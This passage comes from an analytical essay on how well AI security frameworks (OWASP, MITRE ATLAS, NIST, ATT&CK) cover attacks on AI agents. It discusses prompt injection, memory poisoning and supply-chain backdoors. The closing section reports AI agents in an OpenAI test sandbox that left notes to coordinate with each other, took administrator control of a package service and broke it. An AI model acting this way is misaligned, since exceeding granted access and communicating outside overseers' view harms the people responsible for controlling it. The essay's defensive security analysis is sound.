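Two of the paper's other measures have a more basic problem. The "attack vector potential index" is supposed to show how exposed a framework leaves its users. Madhavan and colleagues sort the concerns by root cause, such as an ambiguous specification or an under-defined process. They multiply each cause's share of the concerns by its share of the total risk, then add up the results. The index is high when most concerns have the same cause and low when the causes vary. ALTAI has the highest index, 0.51, mainly because 19 of its 28 concerns come from under-defined processes. A framework with a single trivial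 fault would get a 1, the worst possible value, and adding a fault of a different kind would improve its score.

The average "root cause vulnerability score" contains even less information. Each cause's score is its share of the total risk, so the scores add up to 1 and their average is 1 divided by the number of causes. The average is 0.33 for ALTAI, whose concerns have three causes, and 0.25 for the other two frameworks, whose concerns have four. In the revised abstract of July 2025, Madhavan and colleagues still cite these two numbers as evidence of critical weaknesses.

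The concerns are more useful than the measures built on them. The researchers agreed closely on what counted as a concern, and four industry experts reviewed a sample that favoured the most serious ones. The experts dismissed nine of the NIST concerns because competent staff could handle them safely. A company that follows the AI RMF could review the remaining concerns and write its own definition of "acceptable limits".

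Madhavan and colleagues also accept that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were written for other purposes, and they criticise organisations that rely on them for security. The NIST framework was also written for another purpose. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes the framework's four functions as high-level categories of activities. Under one of these, Map, a company is supposed to identify the risks of its own system. Omitting hidden instructions in emails would therefore be a much smaller fault in the NIST framework than in ATLAS, which exists to catalogue attacks.

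### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), written in response to a NIST request for information, comes closer to measuring omissions because it starts from a list of threats. It covers systems in which several agents share memory, exchange messages and delegate work to one another. The email assistant would become part of such a system if it could pass requests to a calendar agent and a purchasing agent.

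They compiled a technical description of these systems in 86 chapters, then used a generative AI model to look for threats in each part of it, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certificate in agentic AI did the first review. The final list has 193 main items in nine categories, and most of the items include several more specific threats.

In one of these threats, an approval screen shows "Update customer record" while one agent changes a financial database and another calls a payment service. In another, an attacker submits a dangerous request on a Friday to a system that approves requests automatically after two hours. In a third, several agents use the same key to open a database, so no one can tell from the log which agent made a query.

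Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks on every item. A 1 means minimal guidance, a 2 means moderate or indirect guidance, and a 3 means a direct and specific mitigation. They count an item as covered if it scores a 2 or a 3. The table shows their results for five of the frameworks. Its last column, calculated from their counts, shows the coverage if only a 3 qualifies.

| Framework | Covered (2 or 3) | Direct guidance (3) |
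|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic documents | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, a framework for agents | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| NIST AI RMF | 48.7% | 5.2% |

OWASP has the highest coverage in both columns, but its coverage falls from about two-thirds to one-seventh under the stricter standard. ATLAS rises from fourth place to second because it describes specific techniques. The last column is the more useful one for an analyst who needs to know what to do about a threat.

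The names in the table can also mislead, because some rows cover more than one document. The OWASP row covers five, so a company that used only the list of ten agentic risks might have much less guidance than 65.3% suggests. The NIST row covers the AI RMF and NIST AI 100-2, a separate catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Without this catalogue, the AI RMF would probably have scored lower.

The frameworks scored lowest on non-determinism, meaning threats that arise because the same system can behave differently from one run to the next. Their mean score was 1.23, where 1 is the minimum. The next lowest means were for data leakage (1.34) and the exploitation of trust between agents (1.37).

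No framework offered even indirect guidance on five of the 193 items. Three of these concern two planning algorithms: Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible sequences of actions, and hierarchical task networks, which break a task into smaller ones. The email assistant uses neither algorithm, so these three items don't apply to it. The fourth item concerns attacks that exploit efficiency measures and limited resources. The fifth, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", is a catch-all category, which would be hard for any framework to cover.

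The abstract also claims that no framework covers a majority of the items in any category. That can't be right under the paper's own definition of coverage, which is a score of 2 or 3. OWASP's average score for threats to agents' identity is 2.16. If it covered at most half of those items, its average could be no higher than 2, even if every covered item scored 3.

### How the list of 193 affects the scores

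The 193 items serve as an answer key, like the threat trees in the newspaper study. Nguyen and colleagues describe the items as plausible attacks, not confirmed ones. The reviewer revised or removed candidates that were redundant, inaccurate or out of scope. This makes the list more precise but doesn't add threats the model never generated.

The researchers also instructed the model to explain why each threat differed from risks that NIST and others had already documented for single AI systems. This is a sensible way to look for new threats, but it excludes many of the threats that existing frameworks handle best, and the researchers then scored those frameworks on the rest. NIST would probably have scored higher than 48.7% on a list that included ordinary prompt injection, stolen passwords and poisoned training data.

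Authors who propose their own framework have a stronger reason to choose criteria that favour it. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) compares Cisco's new framework with ATLAS, OWASP's work, NIST's catalogue of attacks and industry guidance on seven dimensions, including content safety, supply chain and "unified integration". Cisco's framework gets "Yes" on all seven, and none of the others gets more than one. The last dimension is close to a description of what Cisco set out to build, so Cisco's framework was likely to do best on it.

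Some of the "No" ratings are doubtful, though not all are wrong. Chang and colleagues give ATLAS a "No" for threats involving tools and multiple agents. Three months later, Nguyen and colleagues credited ATLAS with guidance on more than half of their multi-agent threats, and ranked it first of the 16 frameworks on the exploitation of trust between agents. The two teams may have looked at different releases or set different standards, but someone who read only one paper would get a very different impression of ATLAS from someone who read only the other. ATLAS release 2026.07 has entries on the misuse and poisoning of agents' tools, so a plain "No" would now be out of date in any case.

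*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) is more modest, since it proposes additions to an existing guide. It lists new kinds of threat and marks whether OWASP covers them. One kind marked "Not Covered" is confusion in an agent that reads messages from several others with different roles, such as a checking agent that must distinguish their contributions on a shared message board. Hallucination is marked as partly covered, because OWASP treats it as an isolated event and not as an error that can spread from one agent to the next. These are useful suggestions, but the number of gaps does not measure OWASP's quality, because the paper's purpose was to propose missing threats.

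### Comparisons that name the missing attacks

It is easier to check an audit that names specific attacks than one that only gives a percentage. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, describe eleven types of known attack and match them to entries in ATLAS and NIST's catalogue. They found five attacks that ATLAS did not show:

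- Attribute inference: the attacker works out a private characteristic of a person in the training data.
- Property inference: the attacker works out a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of patients with a certain illness.
- Prompt stealing: the attacker reconstructs a hidden prompt from the output it produced.
- Adversarial fine-tuning: the attacker trains an existing model further to make it behave harmfully.
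- Rowhammer: the attacker accesses a memory chip so intensively that nearby bits change, which can expose or corrupt a model.

NIST's catalogue had no match for adversarial fine-tuning either, or for code injection, which ATLAS does cover. ATLAS is public, and its current release is worth checking for these names because MITRE has updated it many times since the guide came out in June 2025.

The company could also use the five names without calculating a score. If it buys a finished model and never trains it on customers' emails, property inference mainly concerns the supplier. But if it later fine-tunes the model on its own mail, a competitor might learn something about the company's business from the model's behaviour. An analyst who relied only on ATLAS as it stood in 2025 might miss this risk.

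*Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) compares two existing frameworks, which avoids the problem of authors grading others against their own list. It examines how well 52 case studies from ATLAS match the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications. The two frameworks aligned substantially but unevenly, with three types of gap. Some OWASP categories rarely appeared in the ATLAS cases, some vulnerabilities were specific to a modality (a type of input or output such as text, images or sound), and OWASP's categories did not capture what attackers do to prepare.

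OWASP's list probably has a gap in its coverage of attack preparation because it is meant for people who build applications, and they can't do much about what an attacker does on another computer. ATLAS has a tactic for preparation, AI Attack Staging, because MITRE wants to describe the whole course of an attack. The gap in OWASP's list may therefore be serious for a team that investigates attacks but make no difference to a developer.

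### Omissions that recur

Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, objects that ATLAS focuses on malicious intent and largely excludes unintentional failures, such as unfair results or a model that becomes less accurate as the world changes. Together, this and the other audits identify four omissions that at least two groups report.

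| Omission | Reported by | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction between agents | Nguyen and colleagues; Chang and colleagues; *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* | The calendar agent passes on a stranger's instructions as if they were its own |
| Images, sound and other media | Chang and colleagues; Ogbanufe and Agrawal | A picture attached to an email contains instructions |
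| Indirect leaks | Kiribuchi and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues | Someone works out from search scores which contracts are in the document store |
| Failures without an attacker | Huwyler; Nguyen and colleagues | The assistant handles the same request safely on Monday and badly on Tuesday |

The frameworks don't all share these omissions. OWASP has a list for agents, and its LLM list includes misinformation, which can occur without an attacker. Kiribuchi and colleagues say OWASP's 2025 list addresses new concerns about multimodal systems, but Chang and colleagues give OWASP a "No" in that area.

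The recurrence of these omissions is still better evidence than any of the percentages, because the groups used different methods and had different interests. It is weaker than four independent discoveries would be, since the groups read much of the same research and often each other's frameworks. The omissions are also ones that researchers already know how to describe.

### Counting the same threat ten times

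Suppose an auditor has a list of 20 threats and a framework covers 13 of them, so its coverage is 13/20, or 65%. The auditor then decides that one of the uncovered threats, leaks between agents, is too vague, and replaces it with ten variants, such as leaks through shared memory, logs or error messages. The framework still covers 13 threats, but the list now has 29, so its coverage falls to 13/29, or 45%.

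If the auditor had instead split one of the covered threats into ten, and the framework covered all ten, the result would have been 22/29, or 76%. The framework is the same in all three cases. The result changes only because the auditor chooses how finely to divide a subject, and there is seldom a correct choice.

Published lists also differ in how finely they divide attacks. Kiribuchi and colleagues point out that NIST's catalogue has three identifiers for model poisoning because it sorts attacks by the type of system and the attacker's objective. They treat prompt injection as one attack, while NIST has six entries for it. A hypothetical framework that covered only prompt injection would therefore cover 1 of the 11 attacks on their list (9%), but 6 of the 22 NIST entries they match to that list (27%).

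In the list of 193 threats, injection has seven items and non-determinism has 34. A framework with excellent advice on injection and nothing on non-determinism would gain less than 4% of the available points for the first and lose almost 18% for the second. Non-determinism has more items because of how Nguyen and colleagues, working with the model, divided up the subject. They don't argue that it is five times as important as injection. Scoring the frameworks against the 1,700 candidate threats would have produced different results.

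An auditor can largely solve this problem by giving each threat a weight for how much harm it is likely to cause:

weighted coverage = total weight of the covered threats ÷ total weight of all threats on the list.

If the auditor splits a threat into ten variants, the variants share its original weight, so the 65% figure doesn't change. But the weights depend on the system. Confusion between agents would have a weight of zero for a company whose email assistant works alone, and perhaps a large weight for a company with forty agents. A framework would then have a different score for each system, which is harder to report as a single figure but more useful to the people protecting that system. The assessor would also need to estimate the likelihood and severity of every threat.

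### Why a perfect score wouldn't show completeness

Even with ideal weights, an audit only compares the threats in a framework, A, with the threats on the auditor's list, B. The auditor can find threats that are in B but not in A, and these are real gaps if they also belong to W, the set of all threats that matter for the email assistant. A score of 100% would mean that A includes everything in B. But a threat in W that is on neither list doesn't affect the score, however dangerous it is.

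For example, suppose two teams had listed the threats to AI assistants before anyone thought of hiding instructions in an email. If each had scored the other's list, both lists might have got 100%, even though they would have missed the attack that OWASP now ranks first.

The overlap between two incomplete lists of threats can be used to estimate how many threats both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals they can't see. Suppose one list has 20 threats, another has 15, and 12 appear on both. If the teams that made the lists worked independently, and every threat was equally easy to find, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The two lists contain 23 different threats, so about two would be missing from both.

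Threat lists don't meet these conditions. Kiribuchi and colleagues, for instance, write that their analysis relied substantially on the NIST report and its sources. If a second team took all 15 of its threats from the first team's list of 20, the formula would give 20 × 15 / 15 = 20, as if no threats were missing. Threats also differ greatly in how easy they are to find, and the obscure ones tend to be missing from both lists. Both problems make the estimate too low, so an auditor who used the formula would probably think the lists were more complete than they are.

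An audit can therefore show that a framework is incomplete by confirming a single threat the framework leaves out, but no audit score can show that a framework is complete.

### A checklist "for completeness"

Huwyler's taxonomy shows how a claim about coverage can turn into a claim about completeness. It divides AI threats into nine domains, such as misuse, poisoning, privacy and drift, and names 53 specific threats within them. It links each domain to kinds of loss, such as fines or damage to a company's reputation, mainly so that a risk manager can estimate how much money to set aside. That could be valuable to a company that now gives every risk the same "medium" rating.

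To validate the taxonomy, Huwyler applied it to 133 incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database, a public collection, between May and November 2025. All 133 fitted, which the paper reports as 100% classification coverage. Huwyler recommends the taxonomy to auditors as a definitive "Audit Checklist" for completeness.

The incidents don't support that recommendation. Huwyler put 81 of them, or 61%, under misuse, a domain for AI systems that people use for "unintended, unethical, or malicious purposes". Almost any deliberate attack would fit that description. A taxonomy with a single catch-all category would also have classified all 133 incidents, but it wouldn't help an auditor. As with STRIDE, almost anything fits into categories this broad, so a score of 100% is easy to reach.

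The database also contains only a selection of incidents. Huwyler suggests that biases and drift appear rarely because companies don't usually disclose such failures. If so, the database is missing many incidents of these kinds, and it may be missing other kinds that nobody has reported. The paper is inconsistent about which failures are most common. Its methods section lists unreliable outputs and biases, but in its results misuse is the most common by a wide margin.

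The same paper's narrower claim, that the taxonomy can help a company identify "known and foreseeable risks" for the EU's AI Act, is easier to defend. A list can record known risks, and a good one may help identify foreseeable ones. An auditor who reads the phrase "for completeness" is likely to expect more than that, and may not look for risks beyond those listed.

For the email assistant, that would be too early. The 53 threats include prompt injection and leaks of personal data, so the auditor would consider the stranger's hidden text. But none of them covers an assistant with more permissions than it needs, or a stranger's instruction that stays in its long-term memory. So the auditor could fill in every row carefully and never record that the assistant can send mail without asking.

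## Do the lists keep up with real attacks?

An audit needs records of real incidents, not just another list, to show whether a list matches what attackers do. OWASP compared its list for LLM applications with such records for the 2026 edition. Hundreds of practitioners had ranked the risks for earlier editions by vote, partly because there was little other evidence. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the project drew up its first list, and that it didn't have enough data to influence the ranking until 2026.

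The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories), which found 6,639 records with enough detail to sort. In the final ranking, the vote counted for 75% and the records for 25%. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project's leaders kept the records' share small because they didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn the judgement of people who do the work. The records could still move an entry by "a tier" where they differed sharply from the vote.

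### A vote and 6,639 records

Infosecurity Magazine and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) report how the vote and the records compared for four of the ten risks.

| Risk | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Vote and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten in the records |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
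| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom in the vote, near the top in the records |

Help Net Security, ReversingLabs and Invicti all give the weights but not the formula. OWASP can't simply have taken a weighted average of each risk's two ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the records, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If sensitive information disclosure came second in both, its average would be 2, and it would lead the list. If excessive agency came third in both, its average would be 3, which would also put it ahead of prompt injection.

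OWASP may have averaged scores instead. Suppose prompt injection got 100 points from the voters and 10 from the records, while sensitive information disclosure got 70 and 60. The weighted scores would be 77.5 and 67.5, and prompt injection would stay first because of its large lead in the vote. Or OWASP may have sorted the risks into tiers and adjusted the tiers, as its wording suggests. The same votes and records can produce a different top risk depending on the method.

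At least one risk that OWASP counted also has more recorded incidents than prompt injection but no entry of its own on the list. Prompt injection ranked eleventh or lower by number of incidents, so at least ten other risks had more, yet the published list has only nine other entries. OWASP may have folded the missing risk into a broader entry, as it did with attacks on fine-tuning, which now come under data and model poisoning.

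### Why do the records contain so few prompt injections?

OWASP explains the low count of injection exploits as a "defense effect", in which "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and treats the low count as a measure of what companies spend on defence, though it gives no spending figures.

This could well be true, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried prompt injection. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often attackers try, or to compare companies with strong and weak defences. The explanation also seems to conflict with the advice throughout OWASP's own list to assume that the model will be fooled. Wilson says attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. Both claims can be true only if the defences that work are mostly outside the model. For example,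 if an email assistant follows a stranger's instructions but can't send mail, the attack may never be recorded in any database.

Under-reporting is another possibility. HiddenLayer (2026), which sells AI security, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and found that 53% had withheld a breach report for fear of backlash, and 31% didn't know whether their organisation had suffered an AI breach in the past year. But under-reporting lowers a risk's *rank* only if it affects that risk more than others, as it probably does for prompt injection. A theft like ShadowLeak may leave no trace on the victim's machines, while a chatbot's wrong answer appears on a customer's screen. If 10% of injections and 50% of false answers became public, 1,000 injections would produce 100 records, while 400 false answers would produce 200.

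The choice of databases also introduces bias. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products, and researchers often find these before any attacker does. EchoLeak has an entry in the public register, although Microsoft knew of no one who had used it against a customer. If a company built its own email assistant and attackers stole data through it, there might be no product to register, so the theft would go unrecorded unless the company or a journalist published it.

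Incidents are also hard to classify. The security researcher Lu (2026), in *Updating HiddenLayer’s APE Taxonomy*, complains that people use "prompt injection" for an attack's delivery, intent and impact all at once. If hidden text makes the email assistant forward a password reset, a classifier could reasonably file the incident under prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency. If outright mistakes affected another 5% of the 6,639 records, about 332 would be in the wrong category, which could easily move a small category by several places.

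A second OWASP publication, a report on agent security released in June 2026, two months before the new list, suggests that the sorting explains much of the gap. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, prompt injection is the common factor in most of the report's incidents, and OWASP links it to six of the ten risks on its agent list. Strong defences seem unlikely to explain why prompt injection is rare in one collection but behind most incidents in the other. Although the two collections cover different systems, it seems likelier that the June report traced incidents to the technique that started them, while the classifiers filed many similar incidents under the resulting harm. OWASP could check this with little work by counting how many of 200 records filed under sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency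 began with injected text.

The same biases may inflate the count of misinformation incidents, because false answers are easy to notice and report. Counting incidents also gives a wrong shop opening time the same weight as a stolen client file. Invicti thinks a rise of two places was "probably still conservative". That may be right, but it can't be judged from the number of incidents without some measure of how bad they were. Giving the records only a quarter of the weight was defensible given these problems.

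The list also ranks risks relative to one another. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, the largest drop of any risk, even though OWASP widened the entry. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent. A company that thought the drop meant less danger might stop checking whether its email assistant's interface loads images from outside addresses, which is how EchoLeak got data out.

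### The 1,075 records that nobody could sort

About 14% of the records (1,075) are missing from the ranking because they lacked the detail needed to classify them. For example, a record containing only "a company's chatbot exposed customer data" could describe an injection, a badly set permission or an ordinary software bug. That gives no reason to think that the attack was new or that it fell outside OWASP's categories.

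A new kind of attack could just as well be among the 6,639. A classifier that has to choose from known categories will put an unfamiliar attack in the closest one, and is more likely to do so when the record describes the attack well. So 14% isn't an estimate of how much the list omits, and estimating the chance of an unseen threat requires a different kind of count.

The 1,075 records make the ranking less certain. If companies tend to leave out the details of embarrassing attacks, the incident counts for the risks behind those attacks are too low.

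### ATLAS from 30 techniques to 101

OWASP can add a risk to its list only when it publishes a new edition, and the 2026 edition was its third. MITRE revises ATLAS much more often. ATLAS lists techniques and their variants, called sub-techniques, such as the "Indirect" variant of LLM Prompt Injection. MITRE (2021) counted 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques in October 2021. By September 2025, according to MITRE, there were 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, and the number of case studies had risen from 15 to 33.

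The September 2025 release was the first to concentrate on agents. MITRE worked on it with the security company Zenity and added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques. One technique is AI Agent Context Poisoning. In its Memory variant, an attacker could leave a standing instruction in the email assistant's long-term memory. Other techniques cover changing an agent's configuration and stealing data through its tools.

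These numbers can be misleading because people often count techniques and sub-techniques together without mentioning it. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, describes the autumn update as 14 new agent-focused techniques. MITRE's notes list only seven techniques, so most of the other seven must be sub-techniques. Vectra AI gives a total of 84 techniques for the November 2025 release.

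The May 2026 ATLAS data file (MITRE, 2026) has 101 techniques. This figure almost certainly excludes sub-techniques, since techniques and sub-techniques together had already reached 112 in September 2025. If so, MITRE added 36 techniques in the first four years or so and another 35 in the next eight months. An assessment that addressed every ATLAS technique in September 2025 would have covered at most about 65% of the May list. Assessments based on ATT&CK age far more slowly, losing about 2% of their coverage from version 19 to version 20.

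(The number of tactics is the same as in 2021, 16, but that is partly a coincidence. The creation dates in MITRE's July 2026 data show that MITRE added four of the current ones between October 2023 and October 2025. The newest is Lateral Movement, in which an attacker moves from one system to others. MITRE notes there that agents make valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary accounts.)

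The catalogue may have grown faster because more people were working on it, rather than because attackers became more inventive. Secure AI, a MITRE project that started in 2024, brought in sixteen outside organisations, including banks, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with helping to develop, update or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

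### OpenClaw

In early 2026 MITRE investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS and diagrammed the order of the steps. The team used these diagrams to identify chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depended on. If five routes to a user's files all rely on the same technique, a defender can close all five by blocking it.

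The investigation also produced new entries. An unofficial reference page, *MITRE ATLAS*, counts seven new techniques in the report. It also lists a registered software flaw, CVE-2026-25253, and a case study of OpenClaw control interfaces that their owners had left exposed. The flaw's number suggests that it was registered in 2026, and MITRE published the report on 9 February, so probably no more than about six weeks passed between registration and publication.

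This is very quick for a framework. MITRE could move this fast because the incidents were public and concerned one popular product it could study. A company's private email assistant would not get the same attention, and its chokepoints may also differ from OpenClaw's, for example if it has no control interface that outsiders can reach. The company would therefore have to map its own attack routes.

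MITRE wants to make such work routine. Cunningham and Dotter report that Secure AI also helped produce the first "rapid response" report on AI incidents. ATLAS is now updated monthly, so new findings can be added without a long delay.

### How long did indirect prompt injection take?

The hidden text in the stranger's email is a good test of the delay because the attack can be dated fairly clearly. Researchers led by Kai Greshake described this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, in February 2023. They showed that an attacker could plant instructions in material that a model would later retrieve, without typing anything into the chat. The four frameworks below listed the attack at very different times.

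| Framework | First listed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM list | August 2023 | 6 months |
| ATLAS | October 2023 | 8 months |
| NIST's catalogue of attacks (AI 100-2) | January 2024 | 11 months |
| ATT&CK | October 2026 | 44 months |

The date for ATT&CK is that of version 20. MITRE says only that this version adds "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", but Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, lists prompt injection among the additions. MITRE had covered the attack in ATLAS for three years by then, so the 44-month delay matters mostly to a company that used only ATT&CK, perhaps because its security team already knew it.

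STRIDE's broad categories had no delay, but a short delay is useful only if the entry is informative. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* is informative, since it explains that websites and files can alter a model's behaviour. However, it covers this indirect form in the same entry as direct injection, so an analyst could assess only text typed into the chat and consider the row finished.

Although six months is fast for a committee, it is slow for a defender. A company that launched an email assistant in April 2023 could have checked every list of AI attacks published by then without finding this one. Attackers had no reason to wait for the lists. A 2021 ATLAS entry, Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis, describes attackers who look up published research on a class of models and reuse any working code they find.

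A list can take longer to cover the details of an attack than to cover the attack itself. EchoLeak became public in June 2025, and in its last step a program automatically fetched an address from the model's output. Invicti reports that OWASP's entry on output handling now explicitly covers programs that do this. OWASP added that wording fourteen months after the flaw became public.

Mappings between frameworks add another delay. The 2026 OWASP list has an appendix that links its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATT&CK. It refers to a fixed version of each framework so that the references don't change without warning. The appendix came out in August, so it can't include the prompt injection technique that was added to ATT&CK in October.

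### Waiting for evidence or listing early

MITRE could shorten ATT&CK's delay by accepting attacks that exist only in research papers, but analysts would then have more techniques to review. If a framework added 20 such techniques and an analyst needed half an hour to consider each one for each system, a company with 30 AI systems would spend 300 hours on them. If attackers never use most of the 20, much of that time would have been better spent on passwords and permissions. Waiting for evidence keeps the list short, but it means a technique is added only after somebody has suffered the attack and told MITRE or the public about it.

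ATLAS mostly lists attack techniques early, and at least once this worked very well. Its entry on compromised AI software, part of the technique AI Supply Chain Compromise, dates from May 2021, though MITRE has since revised the text. One of the incidents it now cites is from December 2022, when attackers inserted a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch, a widely used package for building AI models. An analyst who took the entry seriously in 2021 had more than a year to prepare for attacks of that kind.

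Maturity labels let MITRE list techniques early without treating every entry alike. For example, two sub-techniques from spring 2026 have different labels. AI Service Proxies, which covers services that resell access to AI models and hide who is using them, is labelled "Realized" because threat actors have used such services. AI Agent Configuration, in which an attacker studies an agent's publicly accessible settings, is labelled only "Demonstrated". MITRE has since added a filter to its website that lets analysts look at the "Realized" entries first.

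But an analyst who looked only at those entries would miss the attack that matters most to the email assistant. Indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions come from other people's text, is only "Demonstrated" in the July 2026 data, so the filter would remove it and leave the general entry on prompt injection.

The labels also describe the evidence MITRE has, which can differ from how likely an attack is. MITRE labels the use of preprint repositories, where researchers post papers before review, as "Demonstrated", but the use of journals and conference proceedings as only "Feasible", though attackers can presumably read both. A single case can be enough for a rare attack to be labeled "Realized", while a common one can stay "Demonstrated" for years if victims keep quiet. More than half of HiddenLayer's respondents admitted they had done so.

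So the label is most useful as a reason to look for more evidence. For an entry marked "Feasible", the analyst can check whether the assistant has the features the attack needs, and perhaps try the attack. A successful test on the company's own assistant is stronger evidence than any label, since MITRE has never examined that assistant.

### From plausible threats to documented ones

Evidence about the risks of AI agents can change a lot in a year. The 2025 edition of OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance* listed threats that seemed plausible. The June 2026 edition lists software flaws, suppliers' warnings or breach reports for nearly every category of agent risk.

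Most of the new attack data comes from coding agents, which write and run software for their users and make up 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks. The projects with the most security advisories were n8n, a tool for building automated workflows, with 57, and Anthropic's Claude Code, with 22. A project whose developers look hard for flaws and publish them will have more advisories than one whose developers do neither, so n8n's count doesn't show that it is the least safe. An advisory shows that a flaw existed, but often nobody had used it in an attack, so it is weaker evidence than a recorded attack, though still much stronger than a plausible threat.

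Some of the cases are real attacks. In March 2026 an automated attack program called hackerbot-claw stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, a package that connects dozens of agent frameworks to language models. The program, which needed no human direction after its launch, got the credentials through a compromised setup of Trivy, a security scanner. It then published two versions of LiteLLM with a backdoor. Users downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times in the roughly three hours that these versions were available.

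No list could have named LiteLLM in time. A monthly release is far too slow for a three-hour attack, and seven of the projects that OWASP surveyed publish updates at least daily. One averaged a release every eight hours, or about 90 between one version of ATLAS and the next. Yet the *kind* of attack had been in ATLAS for almost five years. A company that had acted on that entry, for instance by waiting a few days before installing any update, would have avoided the backdoor without knowing that it existed. (It would also have had to wait a few days for urgent repairs.)

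Another case from the report is more troubling for anyone who relies on a table of controls. The coding agent Cursor keeps a list of commands that it may run without asking, such as git branch, which normally just manages versions of a program's code. Researchers found that an attacker could tamper with the agent's surroundings so that these approved commands ran malicious code. The list made the attack easier because the commands ran without the user's confirmation. An assessor who wrote "approved commands only" beside excessive agency would have described a real control, and the entry would have looked just as sound after the discovery.

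Some defences don't depend on anyone listing the attack. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" starts from Willison's three conditions for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Meta widens the third to include changing anything, such as deleting a calendar. An agent may meet any two of the conditions on its own, but needs a human's approval to meet all three. If an attacker invents a new way of hiding instructions, the rule should still limit what an email assistant can leak or delete. The rule doesn't prevent attacks that need fewer than three conditions, such as a stranger's email that makes the assistant show its user a false summary.

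### Familiar steps in a new combination

An attack can also be new even if every step in it is already on the list. Anthropic found something similar when it studied criminals who use AI as a tool, which is a different problem from attacks on AI systems. It compared the actions of users behind 832 accounts, which it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, with ATT&CK. Anthropic reports that these users used AI for all 14 tactics the framework then had.

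By that measure, ATT&CK kept up perfectly. But Anthropic concluded that the framework doesn't fully capture what makes these attackers dangerous. Its summary in IT-Online, *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), explains that defenders have often judged attackers by the number of techniques they use. In this group, the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, a small gap because AI could carry out the difficult steps for anyone. The stage of the attack where they used AI was a better indicator of danger, as was the AI's ability to link many steps together with little supervision. ATT&CK describes the steps one at a time, so a table of techniques can look nearly the same for an expert and a beginner.

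Anthropic chose the 832 accounts because it had enough detail to match them to ATT&CK, so the sample can't show how many attacks would not fit. The sample also contains only people Anthropic caught, and Anthropic itself devised the risk scores behind the comparison. Even so, the small gap between 16 and 20 is a reason to be cautious about judging attackers by how many techniques they use.

Version 20 of ATT&CK, released four months later, partly filled this gap. Besides the new AI techniques, MITRE added an account of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to "campaigns", the part of ATT&CK that records related intrusions as a whole. Defenders can learn from a campaign how an attacker combined the steps, but only after the attack has happened and someone has reconstructed it.

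## What if the AI system causes the breach without an attacker?

ATT&CK and ATLAS both describe what adversaries do. ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial Intelligence Systems (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, MITRE, 2025). Plans for responding to a breach usually assume an attacker too. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), written by a consultant, describes the standard breach as one in which someone steals a password, moves through the network, takes data and leaves traces.

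In 2026 that assumption failed repeatedly. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which their agents took unauthorised actions during training or tests, and about half reached an outside party. The count comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, whose author, an executive at the security company Mitiga, thinks the true number is probably over 80.

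### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' models have, to measure the models' full ability. The models needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service.

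According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in May, when an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed and left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board. On 26 June agents took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised them that they didn't need to stop the run. The service broke down on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

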